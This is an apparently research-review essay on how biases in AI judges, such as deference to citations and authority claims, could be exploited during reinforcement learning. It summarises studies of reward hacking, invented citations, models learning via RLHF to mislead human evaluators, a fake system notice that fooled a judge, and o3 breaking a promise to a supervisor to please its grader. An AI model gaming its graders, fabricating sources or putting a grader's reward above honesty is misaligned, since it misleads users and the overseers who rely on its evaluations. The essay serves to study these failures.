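An auditor could also ask the judge directly whether a cue had influenced it. Judges are fairly good at finding cues in a prompt, but that is a different task from recognizing that a cue changed their own verdict. When Ye and colleagues asked GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3.5 to identify authority cues, both did so in 84% of cases.

In the test by Yin and colleagues with invented studies and jargon, Claude Opus 4.6 chose the wrong answer 106 times out of 500. When it reviewed its verdicts for authority bias, it corrected only 28 of the 106. In a typical failure, it identified the source as fake and the claim as false but still called the verdict unbiased.

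One question was what link Andrew Wakefield's paper on autism had confirmed. The wrong answer was that Wakefield had documented a link between vaccination and autism, and the right one, given with some hesitation, was that there was no link. The model wrote in its review that the paper was fraudulent and had been retracted, but still defended its choice of the wrong answer as addressing the question more directly.

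The model may have been right about its motive, even though its verdict was wrong. Every version of the question included the reference to the paper, so we can't tell whether the reference caused the error. The review prompt also said to report bias only on clear evidence and to answer "no" in ambiguous cases.

The reviewing model also had little basis for judging why it had chosen its first answer, because it could see only the answer and had written no explanation with it. Telling it that another model had made the choice changed its final accuracy by less than 1 percentage point on every bias tested. We would expect this if it was assessing the verdict without any special knowledge of how it had reached it.

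A warning before the verdict worked better. When the model was told not to treat citations and scholarly language as proof, it got 62 of the 106 cases right and made about three new errors elsewhere. Unlike a review, the warning doesn't require the judge to identify what influenced it.

### What an audit can learn from explanations

In the tests by Marioriyad and colleagues, an auditor who searched explanations for mentions of irrelevant labels would miss GPT-4o's clear preference for recent answers. The same auditor would suspect Qwen of favoring one ethnicity on factual answers, although swapping the labels on those answers hardly changed its choices.

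Explanations can still suggest what to test. If a judge often praises references, an auditor can remove them from some answers, add them to others and compare the verdicts. But an auditor who relies only on explanations will miss cues that judges don't mention. The automated bias search by Lai and colleagues has this limitation too. The auditor therefore also has to vary features that no explanation mentions, such as dates and author descriptions.

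Hidden states could help with these cues, but the auditor would need access to the model's internal numbers, which companies don't usually provide for commercial judges. The method also needs matched answers with and without a known cue. And finding information in a hidden state doesn't show that the model used it, as with the models that still encoded a fact internally after adopting their peers' answer.

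## Which cues a policy can produce and which ones training would favour

A judge's bias can distort training only if the policy can write the cue that triggers it. Whether training then makes the cue more common depends on how often the policy already writes it and how the judge scores answers with the cue compared with the policy's other answers.

### What each cue costs

The table ranks cues from easiest to hardest for a policy to produce. The order is a rough estimate based on how much text and knowledge each cue requires.

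| Cue | What the policy has to do |
|---|---|
| "Experts agree" | Add two words |
| Change of tone | Reword the answer, with few or no extra words |
| Invented reference | Add a line in a familiar format |
| Plausible detail, true or false | Add several sentences that fit the question |
| Real reference that supports the answer | Remember or find a suitable source |
| Reviewer statistic, another judge's vote or a model's name in the judge's prompt | Normally impossible, because the evaluator writes this text |

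A policy can still imitate the last kind of cue within its answer. Among other patterns, *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested a fake system notice telling the judge to approve the answer. The judge Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct accepted this notice as a correct answer to 30% of mathematics problems.

The penalty for drifting away from the reference model is small. Suppose a policy cites a source in 2% of its answers, and training makes it cite one every time without otherwise changing how it writes. The KL divergence is then ln(1/0.02) ≈ 3.9. With the β of 0.01 that Bhattarai and colleagues use, the penalty subtracts 0.039 from a reward on a scale from 0 to 1, so training favours citing a source every time if this raises the average reward by more than about 0.04. Even for a cue that starts in only one answer in 100,000, the penalty is about 0.12.

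### How training picks up a cue

Many developers train policies with group relative policy optimization (GRPO). As in the decimal example at the start, the algorithm compares the rewards of a group of answers to the same question. It makes each answer more or less likely according to its group-normalized advantage,

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / σ,

where rᵢ is the answer's reward, r̄ the group's average reward and σ the standard deviation of its rewards.

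For training to favour a cue, the cue must appear in some of the policy's answers, because the algorithm learns only from answers the policy has written. Answers with the cue must also score above their group's average more often than below it.

Suppose a policy writes eight wrong answers to a hard question, and the judge accepts only the one with a fake reference. That answer has an advantage of about 2.5, and the other seven have −0.35 each. On an easier question where the judge accepts six of the eight answers, each accepted answer has an advantage of 0.54. The same fake reference can therefore have more than four times as much influence on training when the question is hard.

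### Exposure

Lyu and colleagues predict which weakness of a judge a policy will exploit first. For each pattern, they multiply the policy's propensity (how often it produces the pattern before training against the judge begins) by the judge's false-positive rate (how often it wrongly accepts the pattern). The product is the pattern's exposure. Multiplying exposure by the number of answers in each training step gives the expected number of rewarded answers with that pattern.

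Suppose the policy writes 256 answers per step. If 2% of them contain one pattern and the judge accepts 60% of those, the pattern yields 256 × 0.02 × 0.60 ≈ 3.1 rewarded answers per step. A second pattern that appears in 0.5% of answers, with 90% of those accepted, yields only about 1.2. Training should reinforce the first pattern sooner, although the second fools the judge more reliably.

To test this, Lyu and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, on mathematics problems with whole-number answers. The judge compared each answer with the correct one, and its verdict was the only reward. The 14 patterns were degenerate answers, such as a lone opening brace, the words "Thought process:" or a bare claim to be correct.

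The researchers found only 19 such answers among 174,760 from the original policy, so they first fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, replacing some with examples of the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples, and the researchers rotated these shares across three versions of the policy.

The policy exploited a pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs, which used seven judges. The first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest false-positive rate in only six and the highest propensity in only two. In these runs, the policy never exploited a pattern that started below 1.92 expected rewarded answers per step.

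The false-positive rate alone predicted well which patterns the policy would exploit at all, with an AUC of 0.937 compared with 0.974 for exposure. Knowing the propensity helped more with predicting which pattern would come first.

A judge's general accuracy poorly predicted whether policies would exploit it. On hard problems, policies exploited the more accurate of two judges from the same family in all three runs, and the less accurate judge in only one. The more accurate judge accepted a lone brace on 63% of problems, and the other did so on 13%.

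### Why the first winner can lose

Two further runs by Lyu and colleagues closely match the example with 256 answers. The researchers added only two patterns to the fine-tuning data, both resembling authority cues. The policy wrote the first, "After analyzing this problem with my advanced algorithms, the answer is correct," about 2.1% of the time, and the judge accepted it 61% of the time. The policy wrote the second, a claim that certain theorems proved the answer, only about 0.5% of the time, but the judge accepted it 90% of the time.

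In both runs, the policy first exploited the claim about algorithms, after 50 or 60 steps. In one run, the claim about theorems later replaced it. Once the claim about algorithms filled most groups, the average acceptance rate approached that claim's own rate, so only a pattern that the judge accepted more often could still become more common. In the other run, the policy had stopped writing the claim about theorems, and the claim about algorithms remained. Exposure therefore predicts which pattern the policy exploits first, but not always which one it exploits at the end of training.

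Whether a pattern beats the average also depends on how hard the questions are. Early in training, the more vulnerable judges accepted about 20% of answers to hard questions and 64% of answers to easy ones. A pattern accepted 60% of the time is therefore well above average on the hard questions but slightly below it on the easy ones. All the exploitation in the main runs occurred on hard questions. On easy ones, even patterns with an exposure as high as 9.4 rewarded answers per step did not spread. The two sets of questions also came from different mixes of sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole difference.

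### Patterns in otherwise normal answers

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested patterns that can accompany a real answer. They trained Qwen3-4B on a judge's score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second judge detected a chosen pattern. Each run rewarded one pattern, so differences in how soon the patterns spread probably come mostly from the policy. The table shows when exploitation began and how often the policy produced each pattern when asked to.

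| Rewarded pattern | Success when asked | Start, instruction-following tasks | Start, health questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific words | 100% | Step 116 | Step 91 |
| Blessing phrases | 99% | Never | Step 68 |
| Self-praise | 95% | Step 478 | Step 460 |
| Strict output format | 66% | Step 301 | Never |

Self-praise was easy to write but took longest to spread. Early in training, the odds of self-praise were about half as high in good answers as in poor ones, so rewarding quality discouraged it. The specific words were about as common in good answers as in poor ones and spread much sooner. The researchers suspect the two patterns that never spread were too rare in those tasks.

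How hard a pattern is to write seems to affect how fast it spreads afterwards. The strict format took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of high-scoring answers, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.

These results cover only eight combinations of pattern and task, with one small policy. They suggest that a policy rewarded for references would learn to include them sooner if its better answers already tended to have them.

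### Shifts that leave the verdict unchanged

A cue that doesn't change the verdict can still change the reward if the reward is a score or a probability. For example, *SERPO* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) bases rewards on the judge's probability that an answer meets each criterion, because pass-or-fail verdicts produce too many ties. If a cue raises this probability from 0.60 to 0.65, it can raise the reward even though the answer would have passed without it.

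In the tests by Lukassen and colleagues, cues often moved a typed decision model's probability by more than 0.10 without changing its verdict. Sending the same prompt again moved the median model's probability by only about 0.003.

Group normalization can make a tiny shift in score as influential as a changed verdict. Suppose a judge scores seven equally good answers at 0.80 and an eighth, identical except for a cue, at 0.82. The average is 0.8025 and the standard deviation is about 0.0071, so the answer with the cue has an advantage of about 2.5. It would have had the same advantage if the judge had accepted it and rejected the other seven.

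Wang (2026) proves in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* that the size of a bonus cancels out in this way when the bonus is the main difference within a group. In Wang's experiments, agents doing simulated household tasks received a small bonus for predicting what they would observe next. Making the bonus ten times smaller hardly changed its influence, and the agents ended up failing almost every task whatever the size of the bonus. The experiments didn't involve an AI judge, so they support the arithmetic but don't show that judges' biases have this effect.

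Real scores also vary by chance. *ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that judges' scores within a group often fall in a narrow range, such as 0.8 to 0.9, and that chance variation can be about as large as the differences between answers. Normalization magnifies both this variation and any bias. The chance variation should mostly average out because it raises the scores of different answers each time, but a bias towards a cue pushes the policy in the same direction at every step.

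Some developers avoid the problem by not dividing by the standard deviation. *Long-MDR* (2026) omits this step so that small fluctuations in the judge's scores stay small. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, instead reward each answer according to the share of comparisons it wins. They train image generators and describe this method as robust to small biases. But it may not help much with cues that decide close comparisons. If eight answers are equally good, a slight preference for the one with a citation could let it win every comparison.

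### Applying this to citations and consensus claims

The exposure study used degenerate answers to mathematics problems, so applying its results to authority or consensus rhetoric is an inference. A lone brace replaces the whole answer, whereas a policy adds a citation to an answer that the judge might have accepted anyway. The relevant measure for a citation is therefore how much it changes the judge's acceptance rate.

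Suppose 20% of a policy's answers cite a source, and citing one raises the judge's acceptance rate from 40% to 50%. With 256 answers per step, 256 × 0.20 × 0.10 ≈ 5 extra answers are rewarded because they cite a source. A common cue with a modest effect could therefore spread sooner than a rare one that almost always fools the judge.

Training should make invented citations rarer if the judge penalizes them, as the 2026 judges do in comparisons, and more common if the judge rewards them, as GPT-3.5 Turbo does. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) similarly finds that a naive measure based on surface features would reward invented citations.

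A judge that penalizes invented citations on average may still reward some of them. Lyu and colleagues found that the acceptance rate of a single string could differ from the average for its family of patterns by up to 67 percentage points. A policy that writes references in many formats might use one that the judge rewards, and training would then favour that format.

We don't know how often policies write consensus phrases such as "experts agree" or how much these phrases change an answer's score. They are so easy to add that even a small reward could be enough to spread them. It is clearer how training could favour added detail, since policies already explain many of their answers and explanations made image judges accept more wrong answers. Where every answer in a group has an explanation, training would favour the most convincing explanations, whether or not they are true.

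The pressure to add a cue fades once every answer in the group has it, because the cue then raises the average reward by as much as it raises each answer's own. But a judge that rewards the cue would score an answer without it below the others, so the policy could keep using the cue long after it stopped giving any answer an advantage.

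## Evidence that trained models have taken up citations and consensus talk

Training could spread citations and consensus phrases wherever a judge rewards them, but it is harder to show that it has. AI assistants cite far more than the raw text predictors that developers build them from. They may do so because a judge rewarded citations, because they imitate example answers, or because users ask for sources.

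### What would count as proof

The most direct test would train several copies of one policy and change only how the judge treats the cue:

1. For one copy, the judge gives higher scores to answers with references. For a second it ignores references, and for a third it penalizes them.
2. The questions, the number of training steps and the limit on answer length stay the same, and the researchers repeat each run several times.
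3. Throughout training, the researchers count the references with a tool that plays no part in the reward, and check which of them exist.

If references became more common in the first copy than in the second, and rarer in the third, the judge's reward would be the cause. Checking that the references exist matters because a policy that learns to cite real, relevant sources has improved. The change is reward hacking only if the score rises while the answers get worse.

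Even this experiment would show only that a reward can make citations more common. To show that this happened in a particular released model, researchers would also need to know how the judge used to train it scored citations, and outsiders usually don't have that information.

### Rewarding a cue on purpose

The rubric experiments by Wang and colleagues come closest to this design, because they changed what the judge rewarded. Each run gave a bonus for one pattern, and the policy took up that pattern in six of eight runs. The researchers also trained the policy without any bonus, which shows how much each pattern lowered performance. The table gives benchmark scores for the runs in which the pattern spread.

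| Training | Instruction-following score | Health score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7 | 42.8 |
| No bonus | 33.3 | 47.4 |
| Bonus for specific words | 27.3 | 44.4 |
| Bonus for self-praise | 23.7 | 36.1 |
| Bonus for a strict format | 27.3 | – |
| Bonus for blessing phrases | – | 43.2 |

Self-praise did the most damage. It is also the closest of the four to an authority cue, since the answer claims to meet every requirement, much like the "correct code" comment that misled judges of programs. But no run rewarded citations or claims of consensus. The separate bonus was also large, while an ordinary judge's bias toward a cue would probably be weaker and less consistent.

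Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, did reward citations, though with a formula instead of a judge. They trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions with

reward = 1.0 × citations + 0.7 × legal jargon + 0.3 × length,

where each quantity is measured relative to the original model's answers. Whether the answer was right made no difference. The average number of citations per answer rose from 0.056 to 0.609. Answers also grew from 107 to 193 words, but length alone can't explain the rise, because citations became about eleven times as common while answers didn't even double in length.

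The share of the policy's answers that stated a yes or no in the required format fell from 90% before training to 11% afterwards, mostly because the text reached the length limit first. Every case name the researchers extracted from the trained model's answers looked plausible, but they checked only the form of the names, so an invented case would have passed.

The experiment shows that citations can spread from a low starting rate when they are rewarded. However, a formula that counts citations never penalizes one, while the 2026 judges mostly penalize invented references. The formula also rewarded jargon, and some of the citations may have come with the legal style.

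*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a related case with real judges. The trained models came to appeal to the authority of usage policies they had made up, though nobody had set out to reward this.

### Citations at each stage of training

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, by Zain Naboulsi, tracks citations through the training of released models. It covers 12 checkpoints (saved versions) from three families of open models. Each family has a base model, trained only to predict text, and three post-trained versions: one fine-tuned on example answers, one trained further on preferences between answers, and the final release.

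The 900 questions ask for sources in US federal case law, academic research and medicine. A third have a well-known source, a third have a real but obscure one, and a third have none, so any citation must be wrong. The models answered each question under four prompts, which gave 43,200 answers. Naboulsi looked up the citations in databases and had an AI judge with web search check any that the databases didn't confirm. An answer counts as fabricating if at least one of its citations is invented, and as honest if it has no citations.

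On the questions with obscure sources, the estimated fabrication rate rose from 4.8% for base models to 56.7% for the final releases. Part of this rise comes from the final releases citing sources more often. For example, the share of answers that included a citation rose from 5% for the base version of OLMo 2 13B to 76% for the final version. The next table shows the average number of citations per answer, real or invented, across all questions and prompts.

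| Family | Base | After example answers | After preference training | Final release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.26 | 0.89 | 1.37 | 1.41 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 0.24 | 0.91 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.09 | 0.76 | 1.33 | 1.31 |

The first big jump comes from fine-tuning on example answers, where the model imitates text and no judge scores its output. Reward hacking by that model can't explain this step. (Models that earlier rewards had shaped may have written some of the examples, but then the reward acted on a different model.)

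Preference training is a better candidate. It raised the number of citations per answer by 53% to 75% in all three families, as we would expect if the preferred answers tended to cite more. The odds of a fabricated citation also rose, to about 10 times those of the base models after fine-tuning and 17 times after preference training, though the margins of error overlap. The last training stage added almost nothing. Nobody varied the preferences, so the increase could also be a side effect of training for fuller or more obedient answers.

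### Asking for citations

The study's clearest result comes from changing the prompt while keeping the models the same. The table gives the estimated share of answers with an invented citation.

| Models | Plain question | With a request for at least two citations | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 9.0% | 0.8% | −8.3 points |
| Post-trained | 34.2% | 73.7% | +39.5 points |

The two changes differ by 47.8 points. Longer answers have more room for citations, so Naboulsi also asked for answers of similar length with no mention of sources in the prompt. Post-trained models then fabricated citations in about 45% of answers, 28 points less than when asked for citations, so length explains only a minor part of the effect.

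Base models mostly stopped citing when asked for citations, so their low rate isn't a sign of care. The low rate also doesn't hold for every base model. When Naboulsi added three more checkpoints, the base version of Qwen2.5-72B went from 48% to 72%, much like a post-trained model. The difference between base and post-trained models shrank to 41.5 points but remained highly significant.

Instruction-following could explain all of these results. A model that has learned to do what users ask, but can't look anything up, will invent references when a user demands two, even if no judge ever rewarded a reference. This could also explain the results with the plain prompt, since the questions themselves ask for a source. Naboulsi accepts that the design can't distinguish instruction-following from reward hacking. The two may also overlap, because a judge that rewards compliance without checking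 the references would teach both.

### A prediction that failed

Before collecting any data, Naboulsi registered a prediction that would have supported the reward hacking explanation if confirmed. If rewards had taught models to fabricate, the fabrication rate should rise most steeply on questions with obscure sources, where a real source exists but the model probably doesn't remember it. The rate rose about as steeply on questions with well-known sources. The study had a 73% chance of detecting an effect of the expected size with 12 checkpoints and an 83% chance with 15. With 15 checkpoints, the estimated rise was slightly steeper for well-known sources.

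The broad rise in citations is evidence against the idea that the policy invents citations only on the questions where they are most useful. It is weaker evidence against a simpler kind of reward hacking, in which the judge rewards citations on every question without checking them, and the policy learns to cite everywhere. But imitation and instruction-following would also produce a broad rise, so the result doesn't support reward hacking either.

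### Would an evaluator have rewarded the citations?

Naboulsi also built a simple stand-in for a careless evaluator. It receives four surface features of an answer: the number of citations, their format, and whether the authors and the journals or courts look plausible. It has no information about whether the sources exist. On answers from a model family not used in its training, it preferred the post-trained model's answer to the base model's in 86% of pairs.

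Nearly all of this preference comes from the number of citations. When both answers had the same number, the rate dropped to 52%, and most of those pairs were ties. The test therefore provides little evidence that convincing-looking details would affect the stand-in's preference.

The stand-in learned from 14,400 answers, half of them from post-trained models, and it seems to have learned to prefer that half. If so, the 86% mainly confirms that post-trained models in another family also cite more, and we can't infer from it what the evaluators in the original training preferred.

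The fabrication rates are approximate. In a check of 150 citations, labeled only by Naboulsi, about 78% of those the procedure flagged as invented were invented, and it flagged about 78% of all the invented ones. The AI judge also became stricter partway through the study, though apparently to the same degree for every training stage.

Naboulsi answers the question in the title with "possibly, but not proven", which seems right. The study shows that post-trained models fabricate more and that asking for sources makes this worse. Showing that a reward caused this would require an experiment that changes the reward.

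### Whether people vote for citations

Reward models learn from human preferences, so it matters whether people prefer answers with more citations. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) had visitors to a website compare anonymous answers from AI models that can search the web. They collected about 12,700 votes and estimated how features of an answer relate to its chance of winning.

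Answers with more citations won more often. The coefficient for citations was 0.21, compared with 0.33 for length. All else equal, an answer one unit ahead on the study's normalized citation scale would win about 55% of votes.

The researchers then had a language model check the cited pages in about 800 conversations. Citations that supported the claim had a coefficient of 0.29, irrelevant ones had 0.27, and those that contradicted the claim showed no clear relationship. Voters apparently gave an irrelevant source almost as much credit as one that supported the claim, perhaps because few of them opened the links.

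Miroyan and colleagues stress that these are correlations. A model that reads more web pages tends to cite more, and it may also write better answers. The citations also came from web searches, so the votes are weak evidence about references that a model makes up. Still, a reward model trained on such votes could easily learn to reward the number of citations. A policy trained on that reward model would have the opposite incentive from one trained against a 2026 judge that marks down fake references.

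### More convincing without being more correct

Search Arena is part of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbot answers. In an older experiment on persuasion, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a small Llama 2 model to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers. One reward model was trained on ordinary Chatbot Arena votes, and another on people's assessments of similar arguments. The researchers also trained a coding model, which earned a reward when its program passed the two simplest tests.

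People then judged whether the answers were right, with 3 minutes for each question or 10 for each program. The last two columns show how often they accepted wrong answers.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, assessments of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
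| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved. Invented evidence partly explains the higher approval on the passage questions. In one case, the trained model defended a wrong answer about open-access publishing with quoted statistics and named researchers, and the evaluator wrote that the statistics showed the answer was correct. The model had also invented evidence before training, but evaluators found it less convincing, and it was sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant. Training therefore seems mainly to have made the model's existing fabrication more convincing, although this conclusion rests on examples, not a count.

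Unlike Naboulsi, Wen and colleagues changed the reward. When they rewarded only correct answers, accuracy improved, and people's acceptance of wrong answers rose much less. This is good evidence that the flawed rewards made the models more misleading. But they measured how often people accepted wrong answers, not how many citations the models wrote, and none of the rewards came from a prompted AI judge. The models are also several generations old.

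### Models that side with their grader

In the usual account, a model has to write citations by chance before training can reinforce them. A model that reasons about its grader could skip this step and cite sources because it predicts that they will raise its score.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested for reward-seeking in versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in one training run, which included no safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each version on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other's, the reverse is true. Each copy then had to choose between keeping an explicit promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task.

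| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap between the two copies grew from 16 to 78 points. Across 14 coding tests, later versions also became more likely to use the style they had learned the grader preferred, such as double quotes. The results changed comparatively little when the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and developers.

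These tests cover honesty and programming style, so they show only that training can make a model more responsive to what it believes a grader wants. The method could be adapted to citations by using documents that describe a grader as liking or distrusting references. If a late version cited more when the documents said the grader liked references, that would be evidence that it cites to please its grader. It wouldn't show that training had rewarded citations, because the experiment changes only the model's belief about the reward.

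### Consensus phrases

None of these studies counts phrases such as "experts agree" or "studies show" before and after training, so they don't test whether training makes models use such phrases more. The results for citations are weak evidence on this point, because a consensus phrase names no source that anyone could look up, and judges that distrust an unfamiliar reference may not react to such a phrase at all.

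A researcher could start by searching Naboulsi's answers for consensus phrases and comparing the rates per thousand words across the four stages of training, since the model families, questions and prompts are the same at each stage. If the phrases became more common only after fine-tuning on example answers, imitation would be the likely reason. If they also became more common after preference training, a controlled experiment would be worthwhile. It could use Wang and colleagues' set-up, changing only the bonus so that it rewards "experts agree" instead of a blessing. Both studies should count the phrases separately in right and wrong answers, because experts do agree about many things.
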